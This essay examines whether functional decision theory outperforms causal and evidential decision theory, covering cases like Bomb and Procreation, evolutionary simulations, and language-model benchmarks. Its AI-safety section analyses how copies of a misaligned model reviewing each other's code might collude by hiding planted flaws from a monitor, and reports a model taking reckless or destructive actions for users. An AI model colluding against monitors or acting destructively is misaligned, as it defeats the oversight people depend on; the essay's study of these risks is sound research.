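*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes testing predictors with randomised trials, which suggests a way between the two options. Experimenters could randomly assign different decision procedures to test agents and see whether the forecasts change. They will change if the predictor simulates the agents, but not if it looks only at a gene. This separates dependence from correlation without supposing anything impossible. But the trial measures the *causal* influence of an agent's procedure on the forecast, which an updateless CDT agent would also take into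 account.

A trial of this kind can't show that an agent's choice affects a copy in another cell, because changing one machine doesn't change the other. For copies, the pragmatic agent compares the code. Identical code gives identical outputs on two machines, apart from hardware faults and differences in timing, and Bentham's Bulldog's exception allows for this. The advice that sets FDT apart from updateless CDT is therefore best supported when the agent faces exact copies of itself. Such copies are easy to make when the agent is a program, but no one can yet make an exact copy of a person.

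Defenders of FDT could also accept that the theory collapses into updateless EDT, which MacDermott and colleagues thought might be an adequate replacement. The agent would then ask what it would expect if it learned that a function returned a certain answer, instead of supposing that the function returned something impossible.

An agent can suppose this by conditioning on a different output, as long as it hasn't yet worked out its own answer. Once it is certain that its code returns "one box", its credence in "two boxes" is zero, and conditioning on "two boxes" would require dividing by zero. An AI can read its code without knowing what the code will return, but it has to avoid finding out before it chooses. The chicken rule and random exploration are both meant to keep an agent from becoming certain too soon, and both fail in the Troll Bridge problem.

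## Do functional decision theorists really do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the same argument in the debate over Newcomb's problem: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Schwarz notes that it is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

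### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Written out in steps, the argument against CDT is:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
2. Anyone who understands the problem can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT recommends two-boxing, so it recommends an option that foreseeably does worse.
5. A correct theory of rational choice would not do that.
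6. So CDT is not correct.

Causalists accept the first two steps. Lewis's reply, that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, shows that "does better" in step 3 has two meanings. If it means that one-boxers end up richer, step 3 is true, but causalists reject step 5 because the two groups faced boxes holding different amounts. If it means that a given person would end up richer by taking one box, causalists deny that this follows from the averages.

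Lewis's argument that evidentialists can't face the same taunt holds only when the agent can't see the reward. He reasoned that EDT gives an agent a reason to make any choice for which it expects a rich reward. But in transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, and the predictor gives the million to people it expects to take only one. Defenders of FDT can therefore use the taunt against both CDT and EDT.

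### More utility by which measure?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does better, and finds that they use several measures. Sometimes they count what an agent gets over its whole life, and sometimes what it would get on average if it faced one dilemma repeatedly. Elsewhere they mention expected utility without saying when the agent should calculate it, or count what the agent would get in other possible worlds. Demski, commenting on a draft, suggested using expected utility calculated from the *prior* for the decision problem, meaning the probabilities before the agent observes anything.

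These measures can rank the theories differently even in a single case. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1,000, can do $1,000,000 of damage, and mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Suppose also that each agent meets this blackmailer once in its life, and that its employer pays anyone known to follow FDT $200 less.

| Measure | CDT agent, who pays | FDT agent, who refuses |
|---|---|---|
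| Result once the demand has arrived | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Average over many encounters with the blackmailer | −$1,000 | −$900 |
| Average over a lifetime, including the job | −$1,000 | −$1,100 |

The FDT agent does better only by the measure in the middle row. An accurate prior gives the same ranking as that row, but the prior might be inaccurate. If the blackmailer actually makes the mistake 0.2% of the time, refusers lose $2,000 on average, even though refusing still looks $100 better according to their prior.

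Schwarz makes a similar complaint. He accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he would rather test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he admits he can't prove that it is the right one.

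### Bomb

MacAskill's example, Bomb, makes the difference between these measures as large as possible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box it would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. Her error rate is 1 in 10²⁴. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect.

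Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. Before the prediction, these are the expected losses for an agent that would take Left even on seeing a bomb, and for one that would take Right:

Take Left: D / 10²⁴

Take Right: 100

An agent that would take Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor makes a mistake. The policy of taking Left is therefore better than the policy of taking Right if death counts as a loss of less than $10²⁶. If death counts as a loss of $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average. But for an agent who sees the bomb, taking Left means certain death and taking Right costs $100. An FDT agent still takes Left, because it supposes that if its decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too and there would be no bomb.

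MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring should choose the option with the highest payoff. He thinks this should be one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, because such an agent doesn't need to use expected utility. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the physical world. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

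Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay at the cash machine, but many people who would never take Left would pay the driver. Both choices are consistent with Gauthier's later theory, on which agents should carry out a plan only if they still gain from having adopted it. The hitchhiker who pays is still better off than if he had never planned to pay, but an agent who burns to death is much worse off than if it had never planned to take Left. Bomb therefore counts against FDT without counting against every theory on which agents keep commitments they would gain by breaking.

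MacAskill's story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, and one commenter on his essay pointed out that this matters. Suppose the simulation sees an empty Left box. The best policy is then to take Left if it looks empty and Right if it holds a bomb. The simulation takes Left, and the real agent pays $100 only if the predictor errs, so its expected loss is 10⁻²² dollars. UDT sensibly recommends this policy.

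If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent looking at a bomb can't tell whether the agent itself is real or simulated. A selfish agent would reason that if it is simulated, it will soon stop existing whatever it does, and if it is real, taking Left will kill it. It should therefore take Right. UDT can't give this answer because it doesn't allow for selfish values, which the commenter thought was a problem for humans but not for AI systems.

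Another commenter objected that, before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left. The first commenter replied that the selfish person could still say she had made no such commitment, and wasn't sure how to answer her.

### How the agent got into the room

Demski replies to MacAskill that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He argues that we should judge agents by how well they do across the whole construction. In Bomb, agents that would take Left almost never see a bomb. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. If Left meant death, Right cost $100, and the problem included no predictor, FDT would recommend Right.

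He adds that this defence doesn't rely on impossible suppositions. One can represent Bomb as a one-player game with a tree of choices and chance events. The strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree includes taking Left. An agent takes Right only if it also requires each choice to be best when it is made, a requirement that CDT includes and UDT drops.

The agent in Bomb differs from the gambler in an important way, because the agent can still escape for $100, while a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide. Any gambler who could cancel a ruinous bet for $100 after seeing the result would do so. Demski could reply that a bookmaker who foresaw this wouldn't have offered such good odds. That is true, but it is a reason to *be* someone who doesn't cancel, and MacAskill could agree and still think the agent in the room should take Right.

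Demski's standard gives a less alarming answer in a more realistic version of the case. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor might be a prankster, who would put a bomb in Left regardless of any prediction and write the same note. If death again counts as a loss of $10 million, being disposed to take Left saves $100 with a genuine predictor and loses about $10 million with a prankster. Judged by the prior, taking Left is better only if a genuine predictor is at least 100,000 times as likely as a prankster. It is hard to imagine anyone having such a prior, so an updateless agent would take Right in almost any version of the story that could really happen. MacAskill can stipulate that there is no prankster, but then he is relying on our intuitions about a kind of certainty that nobody has ever had.

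Schwarz rejects Demski's starting point because he thinks how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. The LessWrong user dxu objected that the victim in a blackmail story might be a real person or a hypothetical version in somebody's prediction, and that the victim's decision about whether to pay determines which one they are. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

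### Procreation

In Bomb, an FDT agent does badly only when a predictor makes an extremely rare mistake. In Schwarz's Procreation case, the agent does badly even if no one makes a mistake. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

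Say that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with a child is worth 40, and never existing is worth 0. Let p be his credence that his father followed FDT, and suppose his father would have had a child anyway if he didn't. If the man follows FDT, he compares these values:

FDT returns "have a child": 40

FDT returns "don't": 100 × (1 − p)

If p is above 0.6, the FDT agent has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent in the same position notes that it already exists, stays childless, and gets 100. Schwarz uses the case to show that an FDT agent considers both the effects of its own dispositions and what would follow if everyone else who uses FDT chose differently.

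A commenter called artifax replied that the story is inconsistent. If every ancestor followed FDT and faced the same choice, the family must go back forever. If it doesn't, the first ancestor didn't owe his existence to such a choice, had no reason to make himself miserable, and would have stayed childless. No designer would have to choose a theory for an agent in an impossible situation. Schwarz answered that he never meant the correlation to be perfect, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

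The story can be made consistent. Suppose a man who had never heard of FDT had a child, and the family has followed FDT ever since. A descendant who doesn't know how long ago this was can be confident that his own father followed FDT, and will usually be right. The family also does better with FDT in one statistical sense. Consider the first ten possible descendants. If they all have children, all ten exist with lives worth 40. If FDT had told them not to, only the first would exist, with a life worth 100, and the average over all ten would be 10. But if we count only people who exist, the average is higher without children, at 100 rather than 40. So whether the family does better with FDT depends on whether people who are never born belong in the average.

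### Fair problems

Like Greene, Yudkowsky and Soares set aside cases in which someone punishes agents just for following a particular theory, such as the case of the employer who pays FDT agents less. They claim only that FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT in all "fair" dilemmas, and often better. A dilemma is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma.

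Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, he thinks EDT agents will often outperform FDT agents. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. A causalist can use the same argument to dismiss the other cases in which FDT supposedly does better. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he says it is "tailored to FDT".

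Even with FDT's own notion of dependence, the restriction doesn't exclude the awkward cases. Bomb is fair because everything depends on what the agent would do when it sees the bomb. Procreation should count as fair too, although the man's existence depends on what his father did. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, each prisoner's sentence depends on what the copy does, and Yudkowsky and Soares count that case as a success for FDT. If the copy's act counts as the agent's behaviour because both compute the same function, the father's act should count as the man's behaviour for the same reason.

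MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares, by their own admission, can't define the class of fair problems. Demski agrees that they should have done better, and thinks one-player games would have given them a definition. Payoffs in the game tree depend only on chance and the player's moves, so the tree can't represent someone who punishes followers of a particular theory. The claim that UDT gets the most utility then has a clear meaning, which is that no other strategy has a higher expected value under the prior. Demski acknowledges that this leaves out multiplayer games and uncertainty about mathematics.

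Within such a game the claim is true by definition, because UDT is the rule of picking the strategy with the highest expected value by the prior. The dispute is then about how to draw the tree. To make Bomb a one-player game, one has to treat the simulated choice as a move by the same player, who can't tell which of the two moves she is making. A causalist would draw the prediction as a chance event before the agent's only move, and on that tree taking Right is the best strategy.

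### Letting the theories compete

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to answer this question by simulation. Ten thousand agents of three types played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Defectors, who represented CDT agents, always defected, and Cooperators always cooperated. FDT agents compared the expected utility of each output of their function, assuming that other FDT agents who received the same signal would do the same. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1.

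Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. With equal numbers of each type, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for an FDT agent, 6.1 for a CDT agent and 3.1 for a Cooperator. FDT took over the population through a process in which, each generation, successful agents were more likely to reproduce, unsuccessful ones were more likely to die, and 0.1% of agents changed to a random type.

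When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually came to dominate. They also took over when most agents started out as CDT agents, but only if agents sometimes changed type at random. Without these random changes, CDT agents kept a majority of about nine to one. FDT agents began to cooperate with each other only once the two types were about equally common. In a simulation of transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor, FDT spread quickly even when every agent started out following CDT.

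The prisoner's dilemma simulation selects for behaviour, and FDT isn't the only way to produce that behaviour. An agent with the fixed rule "cooperate with anyone who seems to be my type" would have done just as well without calculating any utilities. Topper also left out agents that could fake the signal. Suppose a defector gives off the same signals as an FDT agent. In a population made up almost entirely of FDT agents, it would get

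0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

per game, while the FDT agents would average 6.7 against each other. Such mimics would therefore spread. Once they made up more than about 44% of the population, FDT agents would stop cooperating, and everyone would get 4. Dai's example of a few CDT agents among many UDT agents has the same weakness, because nobody there can tell who is who.

Topper's last simulation was a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 and gets more utility the closer that number is to two-thirds of the average. A third of the players guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. The CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents 21.05, which was exactly two-thirds of the expected average. The CDT agents missed because Topper had programmed them to ignore one another when predicting the average, a simplification Topper acknowledges. A causalist can predict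 what similar people will guess without thinking that her own guess influences theirs. If both groups had predicted everyone correctly, they would all have guessed 20, because the average would have been (50 + 20 + 20)/3 = 30.

### Imposing one theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. In his analysis of Newcomb's problem, he measures a theory's performance by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker imposed it on all of them. He also distinguishes an agent's beliefs from the facts, since a good theory can look bad if its followers are misinformed.

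He uses the measure to defend a new proposal, *personal decision theory*. On his definition, a CDT agent picks the act with the best average effect across the population, while an agent that follows personal decision theory picks the act it expects to be best for itself. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and abstaining is better for the other 40%, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the better choice and 0 from the worse one. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person makes the choice that is better for them and the average is 1.

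Sjölander proves that no theory beats personal decision theory on his measure, assuming that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise and that the choice of theory affects people's utility only through their acts. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including EDT.

Sjölander's theorem depends mostly on its first assumption, which gives followers of personal decision theory exact knowledge of how each act would turn out for them, while CDT agents need to know only the population averages. Most causalists would let an agent use everything it knows about itself, and a CDT agent with the same personal knowledge would make the same choices. Sjölander himself suspects that some writers have meant CDT this way. His theorem therefore shows the value of better information more than that of a new theory.

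The other assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. The average payoff if everyone follows a given theory is then

$1,000 × P(two-boxing) + $1,000,000 × P(forecast of one-boxing)

This is why Sjölander's comparison of EDT with CDT depended on how much the forecasts respond to the theory people follow. He doesn't discuss how FDT performs, but the same comparison applies to any theory that leads everyone to take one box, if the forecasts depend only on which act the theory recommends.

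An FDT agent would take both boxes, though, if it knew that the forecasts didn't depend on its decision function. With accurate beliefs about the predictor, FDT agents should therefore do as well as a population of one-boxers or a population of two-boxers, whichever does better. This is unsurprising, because supposing that one's decision function returned a different output everywhere is much like imagining a policy-maker imposing a different theory on everyone. A causalist could accept that the measure should guide the policy-maker but deny that it should guide a person deciding whether to take one box or both.

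Choosing at random between one box and both can earn more on average than always making the same choice. Suppose people take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². By Sjölander's formula, the best value of p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

### Choosing between measures

Each theory does best by its own definition of expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has higher expected utility by EDT's formula, and two-boxing has higher expected utility by CDT's. MacAskill points out that the disagreement is over which formula correctly defines "expected utility", so claiming that one theory yields more expected utility assumes the answer.

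In *Winning Isn't Enough*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton consider four things that "winning" might mean and argue that none of them does much to settle how an agent should form beliefs or make decisions.

One standard for doing better is avoiding choices that are certain to leave the agent worse off than some alternative. Agents with very different beliefs and methods can all do this. Another is performing well in the long run, but guarantees of this kind depend on the agent being able to keep trying, and some mistakes are permanent. A third is using whatever has worked before. That helps only if the same causes are still operating, and a track record can't establish this without further assumptions. A fourth is recommending what already seems right. Someone who feels strongly that refusing to pay in Evidential Blackmail is "winning" may count this against EDT, but that feeling is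 an intuition about the case and doesn't measure performance.

DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that we also need principles we accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. One reader objected that we accept such principles only because they have tended to lead to correct conclusions. DiGiovanni and Clifton had already answered this with a point they credit to Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that Occam's razor worked until yesterday and will now stop working fits the record as well as the hypothesis that it will keep working, and we reject it only because it is more complicated.

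Comparisons of performance are still useful when people agree on a measure, as a team of designers might, because they can then calculate which theory does best by it. But a causalist and a defender of FDT who disagree about Bomb also disagree about whether to measure performance from before the prediction or from inside the room.

Demski thinks FDT still has an advantage. He says that CDT and EDT agents able to choose how they will decide in future would often choose FDT by their own standards, whereas an FDT agent would choose to stay as it is. Soares and Fallenstein's argument about rewriting weakens the claim about CDT, because a CDT agent would adopt "son of CDT" rather than FDT, and son of CDT ignores predictions made before the change. Stability of this kind also doesn't guarantee more utility, since an agent whose only rule was never to change its rules would be perfectly stable however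 badly it did.

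## Does the research help to build safe AI?

Knowing which decision theory performs best is useful to AI designers only if they can get a system to follow that theory, or at least predict which theory the system will follow. When MIRI published its agenda in 2014, nobody knew what the first very capable AI systems would be like. Most of those in use in 2026 are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing and then from feedback on their own answers. Their developers don't write a formula for expected utility into them, so any method they have for making choices comes from training.

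### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant, was sceptical early on. In 2017 its lead on technical AI safety assessed highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's agenda that includes decision theory. He estimated a chance of about 25% that this work would apply to advanced AI systems.

His main reason was that he knew of no case where a complete formal description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI, the closest thing to a test, didn't seem to have helped in this way. An ideal procedure might also take too much computation to approximate, or lose its good properties in the approximation. Even if theorists could describe a neural network as a rough version of an ideal reasoner, that might not help anyone predict how the network would fail. A large part of his 25% came from the possibility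 that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of the day.

He also noticed that few AI researchers strongly supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found parts of the work novel and impressive, but the reviews suggested that it had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research. Taking this into account, he gave a 20% chance that the research would help significantly if it matured while people did little other alignment work. But he was about 75% confident that training AI systems to reason from human demonstrations and feedback was a more promising approach. That left about a 10% chance that MIRI's approach would be very helpful.

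He made an exception for decision theory as philosophy. He was fairly sure that MIRI had advanced it significantly, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied the work told him so. He blamed the work's poor reception among philosophers on social dynamics and bad communication. Schwarz and MacAskill have since published detailed objections to the theory itself, which makes that explanation harder to accept.

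His guesses about AI have held up better. Today's systems descend from the machine learning of 2017 and learn from human text and feedback, but that hasn't made them safe. In June, Anthropic released two versions of a model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it reports in their *System Card* (2026) that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

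### Powerful systems that aren't ideal reasoners

A machine learning researcher made a related objection in an online discussion of Bensinger's reasons for the work. He thought the first powerful AI systems might not look like the good reasoners that MIRI studied. UDT and logical induction were little help in understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, game-playing systems that were then among the most impressive in the field, and he expected the same of the first powerful systems.

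Another participant pointed out that probability theory and game theory had greatly influenced how people built systems like these. He or she suggested that the study of embedded agents might be as influential if it succeeded as well as they had. The objector accepted this in principle, but he thought powerful AI would probably arrive first. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that an ideal reasoner could be like Carnot's ideal heat engine, which no real engine matches but which explains what limits them all. He wasn't sure there was any such ideal, and he doubted that anyone would find it and learn to use it in time.

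He did think it plausible that people would need MIRI's kind of understanding to align systems *much* more powerful than humans. He planned to align the earlier systems by other means and have them help with the theory. AI agents have begun to help on a small scale, writing most of the Lean formalisation of programs that read each other's code.

### Many copies of one model

This objection concerns how an AI system reasons, but a system's circumstances can put it in one of MIRI's cases however it reasons. A company runs many copies of the same language model at once. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, add that agents working for different people often run on the same model too, because most users pick one of the few most capable models. Developers also run copies of a model in invented situations to find out what it will do after release, which is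 how Lewis thought a predictor would most naturally work.

The match with the thought experiments isn't exact. Two copies seldom receive the same instructions, and language models choose their words partly at random, so copies can answer differently even when their instructions are the same. Suppose an agent knows that it cooperates with probability 0.7 in a certain situation. Then one copy's cooperation is no further evidence about what another will do. An EDT agent has a reason to cooperate only while it is unsure of that probability.

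AI companies became interested in decision theory because they use models to check the work of other models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models would one-box in Newcomb's problem, on the grounds that a model that reasons this way might not point out flaws in a plan written by a copy of itself.

Suppose two copies of a misaligned model each write a program with a hidden flaw, then review each other's programs. A copy gains 1 point for reporting the other's flaw and 5 points if its own goes unreported.

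| | Other copy reports | Other copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | 6 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent reports the flaw, but an EDT or FDT agent that is sure the other copy will make the same choice stays silent, because 5 is better than 1. A developer who relies on models to monitor each other would therefore prefer them to follow CDT.

This preference assumes that each copy cares only about its own program. If the copies share a goal, and each assigns a value of 5 to any flaw getting through, a CDT agent will also stay silent, since reporting gains it 1 and loses it 5. Training monitors to follow CDT would not stop this kind of collusion.

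Anthropic says that models inclined towards EDT may be harder to use as monitors of themselves, but easier for other agents to cooperate with.

### Newcomb-like questions for language models

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. The 407 *capability* questions have correct answers, and might be about what CDT recommends in a given situation. The other 130 are *attitude* questions, about what the agent should do or which theory is more convincing, and have no agreed answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. A second expert checked every answer, so an agent that makes no mistakes should score about 100%.

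The best models are now close to the maximum score. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card for an Anthropic model released in April 2026, describes a stronger model, Claude Mythos, as having nearly reached it. On the attitude questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores agreed with EDT more often. Anthropic found the same for its recent models, and also that a model agrees with EDT more when it reasons more before answering.

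More capable models might only be better at expressing a preference that all models share. This was tested by comparing answers to the benchmark's capability and attitude questions about the same story. A model's overall capability still predicted its attitude after controlling for how well it had understood that story.

In a later analysis, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's and 0.8 for all models together. But Anthropic's main models have also moved away from CDT almost exactly in order of release, so the cause could be anything that changed from one model to the next. One suggestion is that newer models were trained on more text from LessWrong, but nobody has established the cause.

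The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

### EDT or FDT?

Agreement with EDT on this benchmark is nearly the same as agreement with FDT, because the two theories disagree on only a few questions, such as those based on Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. The benchmark's creators explain in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that they included very few cases like the smoking lesion because defenders of EDT deny that EDT gives the wrong answer in realistic versions.

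Some attitude questions measure more than a preference between CDT and EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That answer counts as siding with CDT, but someone who thinks CDT is false could easily give it too.

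If Opus 4.7 followed FDT, it should depart from EDT mainly where the two theories disagree. After the benchmark's creators set aside the questions with this kind of flaw, 17 remained on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT recommend the same thing in 13 of them, so FDT can't explain the model's answers there. The theories clearly disagree in only two, though the benchmark has so few questions of this type that two might be a large share.

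The later model, Claude Mythos 5, provides better evidence of a preference for FDT. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts of attitude questions in which the model had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic therefore thinks the trend may really be towards FDT, although no human expert had checked what FDT recommends in these questions.

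Some of these answers may come from texts in the training data. In the transcript Anthropic prints, the question is the blackmail case with the stock market scandal. Mythos 5 identifies it as a case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, states that they argue for refusing to pay, notes that "no" is the expected answer, and then refuses. This doesn't show what the model would do if a real blackmailer wrote to it during another task.

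### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour in games instead of opinions about theories. They gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma along with a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the model was to the other player. They sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. With a score, the results were:

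| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from never to always, becoming constant somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

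Kundu and colleagues propose a simple model of this behaviour. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b, the similarity score, and otherwise carry on as before. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3. An agent in a cooperating pair that considers defecting then expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

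which is less than 2 whenever b is above one half. At b = 0 the rule is the ordinary one from game theory, where each player takes the other's strategy as given. At b = 1 the agent reasons like an EDT agent facing an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that this is how an ideal agent should reason, and they note that a causalist would defect at any score.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. A second AI system checked it for 17 kinds of justification. Models nearly always mentioned their own payoff and seldom mentioned the total for both players. As the score rose, they increasingly argued that similar reasoners would reach the same decision, in up to 96% of cases. They seem to have cooperated because they expected it to increase their own payoff, and GPT 5.4 mini defected because it treated the other player as someone it couldn't influence.

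The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. Three of them cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. In another test, the models were told that the score compared the two players' random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in that test, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. An EDT or FDT agent would ignore these scores, since matching coin tosses are no evidence that two players decide alike. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models were following either theory, and anyone who can give a model a false score could get that model to cooperate.

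Kundu and colleagues also had five of the models play each other with similarity scores based on their real answers to existing tests. When the score was how often two models had given the same answers to questions about morality or personality, they achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their answers differed so much that they almost always defected. But when each model read the other's answers and explanations from that exam and judged the similarity itself, they achieved about 62% of the gain, because they judged each other to be more similar than the comparison of answers suggested.

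The study mostly used cheaper models playing short games with nothing at stake, and ten samples give only a rough estimate of each rate. Claude Haiku's odd drop in cooperation at high scores disappeared when the instructions named a test as the source of the score. The researchers also tried four other games and found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players. Even so, the study shows that many current models will act on a supposed correlation with another player, which is irrelevant under orthodox game theory.

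### Training against copies

Developers may unintentionally change how their models make decisions. Reinforcement learning could favour CDT, because it often reinforces whichever action earned more than the alternatives. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested this on the model Kimi K2.6. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1.

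They sampled 16 answers at a time and graded each by how well it did, on average, against the other 15. Say that eight of the answers are to cooperate. A cooperating answer meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and a defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors:

Cooperate: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

Training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so the model defects more often until every copy gets 0, although each could have got 1 if all had cooperated. The value-based learner in the repeated version of Newcomb's problem fails in the same way.

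The model's answers to philosophical questions changed too. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and two moved the other way, a net change in about 32% of the answers that had originally favoured EDT alone. The model never agreed before training that cooperating with a copy is irrational, but afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. When the researchers asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, however, it still always answered no, so the change depended on the wording.

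The researchers chose this set-up to make the effect easy to produce. Commercial models are unlikely to train on games that copy the twin dilemma so exactly, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents. A developer might also be able to reverse the effect with further training. The same researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, and each chose FDT all 100 times, so any reinforcement learning those two models have had hasn't made them say they favour CDT.

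### How urgent is it?

Among AI companies, Anthropic has published some of the most direct statements on the subject, though they are short. The decision theory evaluation takes up about four pages of a system card more than 300 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the model, dated 1 September, lists no such evaluation in its contents. In a post on its alignment blog, Anthropic also uses DTBench as one of three tests of conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions where there is little evidence and no practical way to check the answer. Much of alignment research consists of such questions, so a model that handles them well could be a better research assistant, whichever decision theory it favours.

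Wei Dai has complained that, judging from outside the AI companies, mainstream AI safety researchers no longer seem to pay attention to decision theory. Another participant in the discussion replied that it comes up fairly often in conversation with the companies' safety staff, usually when they are considering whether copies of a model would collude against a monitor. Dai thought this less central than the original concern. He said the view on LessWrong was that people had to solve decision theory fully before building a superintelligent AI. Otherwise the AI might give in to threats, get caught in a commitment race or fail to cooperate with other AIs, with potentially catastrophic results.

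A third participant found this puzzling, because they thought these were exotic ways to fail and much less urgent than making sure AI systems don't seize power. An AI able to modify itself might also solve such problems before anyone could exploit it. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case is a counterexample to that last suggestion, at least if the AI starts with CDT and somebody has kept its original code. But the case doesn't show that the problem is urgent, because the designers' choice of bargaining strategy can't do much good until the AI is under human control.

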